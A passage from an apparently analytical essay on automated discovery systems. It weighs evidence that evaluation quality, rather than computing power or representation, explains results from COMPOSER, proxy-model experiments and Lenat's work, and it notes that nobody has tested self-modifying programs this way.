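The results for COMPOSER and the proxy models are the best evidence that evaluation matters in its own right, because the source of the candidates did not change. The Pythagorean triples result supports the narrower claim that judging unfinished work well can matter more than checking the final answer. The last two rows concern a faster computer and, probably, better proposals rather than evaluation.

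No comparison of this quality supports Lenat's explanation based on representation. *Beyond Fixed Representations* argues that the impression that "something new emerged" is not enough to credit a system with extending its own abilities. It calls for ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the difference.

The proxy experiments come closest to testing evaluation and computing power together, since they varied both the quality of the score and the number of candidates. But each candidate was an answer to one question. Nobody has varied both for a program that changes itself, where a bad choice can also damage the search for the next improvement.
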